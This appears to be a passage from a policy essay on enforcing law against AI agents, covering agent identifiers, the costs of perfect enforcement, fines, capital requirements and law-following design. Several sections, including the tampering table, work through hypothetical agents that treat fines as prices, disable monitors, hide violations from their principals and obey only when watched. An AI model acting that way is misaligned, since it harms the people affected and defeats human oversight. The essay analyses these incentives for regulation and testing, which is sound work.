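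An organisation that issues identifiers could gain even more power. If banks and shops refuse agents without a recognised identifier, the issuer can shut a business out by delaying or withdrawing its registration. Chan and colleagues worry that users would feel pressure to choose approved deployers even if those deployers logged too much or didn't support their language. They suggest open-source software for identifiers and point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates, as a possible model. That would reduce the cost of an identifier, but a free issuer can still refuse applicants, so businesses would also need several issuers to choose from and a way to appeal refusals.

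Anonymity would become harder to keep. People can now browse many shops, compare housing or read about an illness without logging in. If they use an agent that has to identify itself everywhere, someone may be able to link these activities to them. Pairwise pseudonyms, which give each site a different identifier for the same agent, would prevent sites from doing this but would not stop the registry. A site that only has to check whether an agent is allowed to see rental listings could do so without requiring an identifier.

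### The case against perfect enforcement

Even free and perfectly private detection might be undesirable. *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (Mulligan, 2008) discusses when to limit enforcement technology and when to use it, with examples such as red-light cameras and automated searches for illegal music files. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that lawmakers wrote many laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion". A speed limit may be tolerable partly because police ignore drivers who are slightly above it. TeachPrivacy describes a Hawaiian scheme in 2000 that used van-mounted cameras to ticket every driver caught at least six miles per hour over the limit. It asks whether such efficient enforcement is desirable for speeding, although nearly everyone would want it for murder.

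Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. They propose that when a government automates one of these, it should deliberately keep human judgement and inefficiency in the others. Customs, for example, could let software record and flag every false declaration but require an officer to consider the circumstances before imposing a fine. The officer might excuse a typing error that would otherwise be fined automatically. Human review also limits how close the probability of a sanction can come to one, which is part of their purpose.

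Lawbreaking can also help to change the law. Custers (2023) argues in *The right to break the law?* that perfect enforcement by technology impedes the development of legal systems. A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010) recalls the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's concern that civil disobedience is impossible where technology prevents the act. It says Rosa Parks would never have reached the front of the bus. Logs and identifiers would not have prevented her protest, which she made in public, accepting arrest. The greater loss would be to people who quietly break an unjust law and show over many years that their conduct harms nobody, because near-certain detection would expose them long before public opinion changed.

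Defenders of fuller enforcement reply that discretion is often unfair. If police ignore most speeding, they can single out drivers they dislike. Bambauer (2015) argues in *The Lost Nuance of Big Data Policing* that filtered data could give police more relevant and less irrelevant information, and could limit their discretion. Defenders also argue that if a law is tolerable only because officials rarely apply it, the legislature should repeal or amend it. Consistent enforcement might make that happen sooner, since influential people would be fined too.

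That may be too optimistic about legislatures, which can take years to repeal a law while people are still punished under it. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, a thought experiment about a device that reports nearly every crime, doubts that perfect surveillance would improve the law. It also suggests that legislators might take over some of the discretion prosecutors now have. They could, for instance, write a margin of tolerance into a speed limit, but they can't foresee every sympathetic case.

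Better detection can make selective enforcement worse if officials keep their discretion over whom to punish. Suppose everyone commits ten minor violations a year and an official wants a pretext to punish a particular critic. If each violation has a 2% chance of detection, the official has an 18% chance of finding at least one on record. At 90%, the official will almost certainly find one. A government that raises detection without punishing everyone it catches therefore needs rules for choosing cases, such as published priorities or random selection, and limits on who can search old records.

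Business rules seem the safest place to start with near-complete detection, because companies can budget for compliance and lobby to change the law, and a false customs declaration is rarely an act of conscience. The objection is much stronger for an agent that handles a person's private messages, travel and reading, because nearly complete records would expose many small breaches that have always gone unpunished.

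### Full logs for risky actions

Many of these costs fall if deployers keep detailed records only where the risk justifies them. The table compares several ways to decide where that is. Surapani and colleagues distinguish low-risk reading from high-consequence changes, but they want authorisation checks for both, so using the distinction to decide what to log goes beyond their paper.

| Basis for fuller records | Source of the idea | Example | How a violator might avoid them |
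|---|---|---|---|
| Type of activity | Chan and colleagues | Financial trading, or platforms that handle pathogens | Give the task to an agent registered for ordinary office work |
| Size of the business or its trades | Chan and colleagues | Companies above a certain size that use agents | Divide the work among several small companies |
| Effect of the action | Surapani and colleagues' distinction | Payments and file changes, but not searches | Steal information without changing anything |
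| Sensitivity of the record | ICLE | Keep tool names and error codes, but limit message content | Put the illegal instruction in a message |

A deployer that logged only payments and changes would have missed copy 118's visit to Supplier A's server, because the agent only read a price list. A better rule would be to log any action in which the agent enters someone else's system, uses a password, handles confidential data or changes anything.

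With a small audit budget, choosing runs by risk can catch many more violations than choosing them at random. In the example with a million actions a day, auditing a random 5% of runs flags 4.1% of violations. If the riskiest 5% contained 60% of the violations, auditing those instead would flag about 49% for the same $670 in computing. Staff costs might be higher, since lawful but unusual work is more likely to cause a false flag.

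An agent or principal that knew the criteria could move violations into the runs that nobody audits. The company could watch for this by also auditing a random 1% of its other runs, which would cost about $127 a day in computing. These audits would catch very few violations, but if the number rose each month, the company would know that its criteria for risky runs were out of date.

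## Whether certain detection makes expected-sanction reasoning harmless

A company audits some runs at random because an agent that weighs penalties may move its violations to runs that nobody checks. If every run were checked and every violation punished, the agent would still compare gains with fines, but the comparison would usually favour obeying, so the agent's reason for obeying might not matter.

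### When calculation and obedience lead to the same act

In the opening customs example, a guaranteed $50,000 fine turns the $10,000 gain from a false declaration into a $40,000 loss. An agent that weighs penalties therefore files the same truthful declaration as a law-abiding one, and customs collects the right duty from both.

This would suit regulators because they can check what a model did, but nobody can yet look inside it and confirm why it obeys. The certainty of punishment would also influence principals, including those who choose agents that will do anything they ask.

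Some economists would go further and welcome certain violations. Suppose a van that uses a closed road causes delays that cost other people $300, and its owner is always fined $300. A delivery agent that weighs the fine against the savings would save $50 by using the road with ordinary parcels, so it stays out. With an urgent machine part it would save $5,000, so it uses the road and the owner pays the fine. A law-abiding agent would stay out both times. If the fine goes to the people who were delayed, using the road for the machine part leaves them no worse off and the owner $4,700 better off.

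The argument assumes that punishment is certain, that the fine is large enough, that whoever owes it can pay, that money can make up for the harm, and that the agent judges the consequences accurately. Detection alone guarantees none of these conditions. Authorities may know about a violation and not punish it, and Australia had not punished the Medicare intrusion by early November. The other assumptions can fail even when punishment is certain.

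### Fines that work as fees

Suppose a violation earns $2,000 and the law sets a fixed fine of $500. An agent that pays the fine every time still makes $1,500 per violation, so the fine gives it no reason to stop. Raising detection from 20% to 100% only lowers its average profit from $1,900 to $1,500. Over 1,000 violations at 100% detection, the principal makes $1.5 million and the authority collects $500,000.

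Whether this is harmless depends on how much damage each violation does. If a violation does $300 of harm, the fee more than covers it. If it does $10,000 of harm, society loses $8,000 more than the principal gains, even with perfect enforcement.

Fixed fines are common. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, gives the example of a $100 fine for failing to stop at a stop sign, whatever the harm or the chance of punishment. An agent that can read thousands of regulations could list those whose fines are smaller than the gains from violating them. An authority could confiscate the $2,000 gain and then charge another $500, so that the violation would lose money however large the gain. The authority would have to know the gain, which the agent's log and the principal's accounts might show.

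### Parties that cannot pay

The threat of liability deters a party only up to the value of the assets a court can seize, so a large fine has little effect on someone with few assets. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, a 2026 essay about agents that nobody can trace to a responsible person or company, compares it to telling a ten-year-old that a mistake will cost $10 million. The child might behave no differently if the figure were $10,000.

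A firm with few assets also has less incentive to limit harm. Suppose a firm has $20,000 and its agent could cause a $1 million loss. A $5,000 safeguard would reduce the loss to $50,000. The safeguard is worth buying for everyone else's sake, but the firm would lose its $20,000 either way, so the safeguard saves it nothing.

If no person or company is responsible for the agent, the agent itself would have to own assets that a court could seize. The essay explores requiring such agents to hold capital, although the law doesn't currently let them own assets. The agent would also need to value money and persist long enough to suffer the loss. Many agents would probably value money because they need it to buy computing power. Persistence is harder to ensure, because the script that runs an agent can call different models, so whatever loses the money may not be what made the decision.

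The amount of capital is also hard to set. Too little leaves the original problem in place, while too much may drive agents elsewhere, just as an 80% capital requirement for banks would drive lending to less regulated firms. The requirement is also circular, because an agent that must post capital to register has to earn or borrow the money while unregistered.

Compulsory insurance could give victims someone to collect from, but a principal paying a flat premium would have less incentive to be careful. To preserve that incentive, insurers would have to charge more for risky agents or require safeguards. In their report on the 2025 workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues note that cybersecurity insurance, which is arguably similar, doesn't seem to have improved security practices.

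Delay weakens a fine in much the same way as a lack of assets. Cooter (1998), in *Models of Morality in Law and Economics*, describes a wrongdoer who receives a benefit *b* now and faces a cost *c* later. The wrongdoer divides the later cost by a discount factor *r*, which is larger when the cost is more distant or less certain, and commits the wrong if

*b* ≥ *c*/*r*

With a $10,000 gain and a $50,000 fine, the wrong is worthwhile once *r* reaches 5. A manager who expects to leave the company before the fine arrives, or an agent whose instructions concern only this quarter's profit, may discount the fine by far more than that.

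### Harm that money cannot repair

O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. The prisoner is rude to a guard, so the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner calls a lawyer, but the lawyer can't return the call until the next day, after the prisoner's eyesight has been permanently damaged.

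The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and sent the same forged note, the prisoner would have nobody to sue, even with a complete log proving everything that happened. The relevant civil-rights statute applies only to a "person", which the agent isn't. The medical staff aren't liable because the agent deceived them, and in the example the state has immunity.

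Changing the statute could provide compensation, but no payment would restore the prisoner's sight, so a fine is useful here only if it changes the decision beforehand. When an agent files a false customs declaration because it wrongly expects to escape punishment, customs can collect the duty later with interest. But if the agent withholds medicine because of the same mistake, even certain punishment can't undo the harm.

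### The damages multiplier

When detection is weak, a larger fine can make up for it. If *H* is the harm and *p* the probability of punishment, the expected fine equals the harm when

fine = *H*/*p*

A violation that does $10,000 of harm and is punished one time in ten therefore needs a $100,000 fine. The factor of ten is the damages multiplier. Polinsky and Shavell use the same logic in *Punitive Damages* (1998) to argue that courts should ordinarily award damages above the actual harm only if the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

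The multiplier has to shrink as detection improves.

| Probability of punishment | Fine that makes the expected fine equal the harm | Expected fine if the law keeps the $100,000 fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $100,000 |

At 100% detection, the old fine is ten times the harm. Craswell explains that an excessive penalty doesn't distort incentives if people can be certain of avoiding it by obeying the rules. But monitors and courts make mistakes. Suppose an importer would earn $500 from a lawful shipment with unusual paperwork, and there is a 1% chance that customs wrongly fines it. A $100,000 fine makes the expected loss $1,000, so the importer cancels the shipment, but it would go ahead if the fine were $10,000, because the expected loss would be $100.

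Reducing the fine too early is also risky. If legislators cut it to $10,000 because a vendor claims to detect everything, and the true probability of punishment is 50%, the expected fine is $5,000, only half the harm.

### Why an average detection rate misleads

The formula is simple if every violator faces the same probability of punishment. Craswell examines what happens when that probability depends on the violator's own behaviour. In his example, a firm has a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm could alter its operations to reduce the damage to $5 million, lowering the expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000. The change is worth $10,000 to society, and ideally it would reduce the firm's expected liability by the same amount.

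| Chance of having to pay after a leak | Damages | What the firm saves by altering its operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, altered or not | Equal to the harm | $10,000 |
| 25%, altered or not | Equal to the harm | $2,500 |
| 25%, falling to 10% if altered | Equal to the harm | $10,000 |
| 25%, falling to 10% if altered | Five times the harm | $50,000 |

The multiplier of five, based on an average probability of 20%, gives the firm five times the proper incentive, because changing its operations also lowers its chance of having to pay. Craswell concludes that incentives depend on how the expected penalty changes with behaviour, not on its overall level.

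A firm can also reduce its chance of paying by hiding leaks. If hiding them lowers the chance from 25% to 10% and the firm changes nothing else, it saves $9,000 in expected liability, or $45,000 with the multiplier of five. A fixed multiplier therefore makes concealment more profitable. A court could remove that profit by applying a multiplier of ten to firms whose leaks it catches only one time in ten. But it would have to estimate the probability for each firm, and Craswell finds that few legal systems, if any, do this.

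An agent that weighs penalties also chooses where to break the law. Suppose customs checks 90 types of goods every time and another ten only 5% of the time. If a test spread false declarations evenly across all 100 types, customs would detect 90.5% of them. Even if every detected declaration led to the $50,000 fine, the expected fine for lying about one of those ten types would be $2,500, well below the $10,000 gain. An agent that knew this would lie only about those ten, and customs would detect 5% of its actual violations, although the test result was accurate.

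Such a gap is more dangerous when many importers use copies of the same agent. A human importer has to notice the gap or hear about it from someone else, but if 200 importers use copies of one agent with the same information, all 200 may find it in the same week. Their declarations might also share a pattern, which could help customs find the rest after catching one, but only if someone there looks for it.

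Copies can also share a mistake. Suppose the true probability of punishment is 30% for every type of goods, so the expected fine of $15,000 exceeds the gain from lying. The agent's estimates range from 10% to 50%, and it lies wherever its estimate is below 20%, so it lies only where it has badly underestimated the risk. Its principal will lose money on average, which may eventually correct the estimates, but by then all 200 copies may have filed false declarations.

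### The incentive to weaken detection

An agent can also try to change how likely it is to be detected. If punishment is certain, the false declaration loses $40,000. If the agent could lower the probability of punishment to 5% by disabling a monitor, the same declaration would make $7,500 on average. A law-abiding agent gains nothing from disabling the monitor because it has no violation to hide.

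A penalty for tampering helps, but one act of tampering can conceal many violations. Suppose the penalty is $200,000, the authority discovers tampering 10% of the time, and a discovery exposes every declaration the tampering concealed.

| | One false declaration | 100 false declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected penalties if the authority discovers the tampering (10%) | $25,000 | $520,000 |
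| Expected penalties if it doesn't (90%) | $2,250 | $225,000 |
| Average result | Loss of $17,250 | Profit of $255,000 |

A larger penalty or better detection of tampering could make the last figure negative. But the authority would then need to protect whatever detects the tampering, because the agent would have a reason to attack that too. Independent records reduce the problem because the agent would have to alter all of them.

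O'Keefe and colleagues cite the philosopher David Luban, who distinguishes Holmes's "bad man" from a "very bad man" who also refuses to pay the fine and obstructs its collection. They think the AI henchmen they warn about are closer to the "very bad man". Such an agent might even hide a violation from its own principal so that the principal could honestly deny knowing about it.

### Law as a price or a command

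Someone who treats a fine as a price may see nothing wrong with paying it. The economist Steven Landsburg, quoted in an opinion piece in the magazine Liberty Unbound, wrote that a driver willing to pay $500 to do 25 miles per hour in a 20 zone "ought to be speeding". The piece rejects the idea that people may commit an offence if they accept the risk of the penalty. On this view, a speed limit is an instruction to slow down, and the fine is there to support it.

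Holmes addressed his advice to people who wanted "to know the law and nothing else", so he may have been offering a way to predict what courts will do rather than recommending that anyone live like the bad man. But the legal scholar Albert Alschuler, whom O'Keefe and colleagues cite, warned that people who adopt the bad man's perspective come to assume that an easily evaded law isn't law at all. An agent that reasoned this way would ignore most underenforced laws.

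The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described an alternative, the internal point of view. People who take it accept a rule as a guide to their own conduct and a standard for judging other people's. They need not believe that the rule is morally right. A driver might think a speed limit is too low and still treat it as a reason to slow down on an empty road at night. The bad man would look for a camera. If every road had a camera, both would drive at the same speed, and they would drive differently only when a camera broke.

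In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), Robert Cooter distinguished a price for something the law permits from a sanction for something it forbids. A price leaves the choice to the buyer, whereas a sanction divides conduct into permitted and forbidden zones, and what a person stands to lose jumps at the boundary. Cooter restated the argument in 1998.

Suppose a factory may emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a day and would save $100 on each further tonne. If the government charges $90 per extra tonne, the factory emits more, and if it charges $110, the factory doesn't, so a small change in the price can change the factory's behavior. If the government instead forbids exceeding 100 tonnes and always fines violators $10,000, a factory that would save $1,000 by exceeding the limit obeys, as it would if the fine were $5,000 or $20,000. Cooter concludes that many people respond when the law changes what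 it forbids, and relatively few respond to moderate changes in the size of the sanction or how often authorities impose it.

This partly supports the case for certain punishment, because a large enough jump makes small errors in the fine unimportant. But at a 5% chance of punishment the expected fine is $500, and a factory that weighs penalties would exceed the limit. Most people might still obey, since Cooter reports that psychologists have found people follow the law more out of internalised respect than fear. A society where most people are like this can get by with modest enforcement, but it will need much more to get the same compliance if it hands their work to agents that only weigh penalties.

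Cooter also observes that wrongdoing becomes more serious as it moves from accidental to reckless to deliberate, whereas a market price doesn't depend on the buyer's attitude. A principal who writes that the fine is smaller than the saving has recorded that the violation was deliberate. A court might increase the penalty because of that record, so a principal who foresees this has another motive to keep the calculation out of the log.

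### Designing agents to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose changing the agent instead of relying on sanctions to deter it. In high-stakes settings, especially government, they would require developers to design agents that rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal but refuse to break these laws for the principal's benefit. The law could bar agents that don't demonstrably meet this standard from certain government jobs, as it already bars some people with criminal convictions.

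The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig distinguishes laws that threaten punishment afterwards from designs that make misconduct difficult in the first place, such as speed bumps. Company law also relies on more than fines. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law, and directors breach their duties if they intentionally cause a violation.

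A law-following design could avoid several difficulties with sanctions. The agent refuses before anyone suffers irreversible harm, and its refusal doesn't depend on whether its principal has any assets. The fault element also matters less, because an agent that never makes false statements to obtain property can't commit fraud, whether or not a court could say that it "knew" a statement was false. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if such agents were reliable, the state could spend less on enforcement and would have less reason to search private records.

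The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods often fail, so even an honest principal who wants a law-abiding agent may get one that breaks the law. An agent could also obey the law in tests but break it once deployed.

An agent also has to know what the law requires. Models have improved quickly at this. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and its o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025. Exams supply the relevant facts, though, and an agent at work may lack some of them, such as whether a client gave permission. It could ask a lawyer in difficult cases, but asking every time would make the agent slow and expensive.

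One suggestion from the workshop is that agents predict how a court would rule. Holmes's bad man does this too, but he also considers how likely the case is to reach court. A law-following agent would ask only how the court would rule if the case came before it. If a court would almost certainly find a declaration false but customs checks only 5% of such goods, the law-following agent refuses to file it, while the bad man is willing to.

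Even a correct prediction leaves choices to the designer. The workshop participants asked whether an agent should follow a statute's literal text or its purpose, and how it should interpret a rule that favours consumers over companies or the reverse. A company that sold millions of copies of an agent would apply its answers to all of them. Strict obedience would also bring back the problems of perfect enforcement. The workshop report suggests that an agent should probably not obey many laws perfectly, so somebody has to decide which laws it need not follow strictly.

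Refusals can themselves be unlawful. If an agent learned during training that men commit more violent crimes than women, it might refuse to give a man information that it would give a woman, and this could breach discrimination law.

Some participants also doubted that private companies need a special design rule. They thought courts could adapt the rules that make employers and companies liable for what their workers do, and that market pressure would help. Few of them were as confident about government, where officials' immunity and possible pardons weaken punishment after the fact.

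### Whether detection replaces the design or checks it

If violations were almost always detected and properly sanctioned, and violators could almost always pay, designing agents to follow the law would add little benefit for violations that money can repair. Small overcharges by a solvent company might come close to meeting these conditions. A regulator could let the company use any agent it liked, as long as the company returned each overcharge and paid a suitable fine.

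Most of the earlier cases are further from perfect. A law-following design would be most useful where punishment is unlikely or comes too late, but a failure of the design is often hardest to notice in those cases. Logs can help find such failures by showing whether the agent obeyed the law in deployment as it did in tests, and identifiers let an authority find other copies with the same fault. Detection also covers agents whose developers never adopted the design.

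Combining law-following training with detection may leave more undetected violations than their separate success rates suggest. Suppose principals give their agents 1,000 profitable illegal orders. If the agents carry them all out and an authority detects 76%, it misses 240. If the agents refuse 95% of the orders, 50 violations remain, and the authority misses 12 at the same detection rate. But an agent whose law-following training has partly failed might obey illegal orders mainly when it expects nobody to notice. If the authority therefore detects only 5% of the 50 violations, it misses about 47.

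Training with good detection might produce a more reliable disposition to comply. Cooter argues that punishment can improve character. His example is children, who are so bad at pretending that the easiest way for them to appear honest is to be honest. A developer that penalised every violation during training might have similar success with an agent that couldn't fool the monitor, but if the agent could fool it, the same training might reward better concealment.

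A regulator could test for this by giving the agent profitable chances to break the law in settings that appear unmonitored, while secretly recording the results. If the agent committed no violations in 3,000 independent trials, the regulator could be about 95% confident that the true rate in such settings was below one in 1,000. The agent would have to believe that nobody was watching, and the trials would have to resemble its real work. If it refused illegal orders in openly monitored trials but followed them in the secretly recorded ones, the regulator would know that its compliance with the law depended on whether it expected to be detected.
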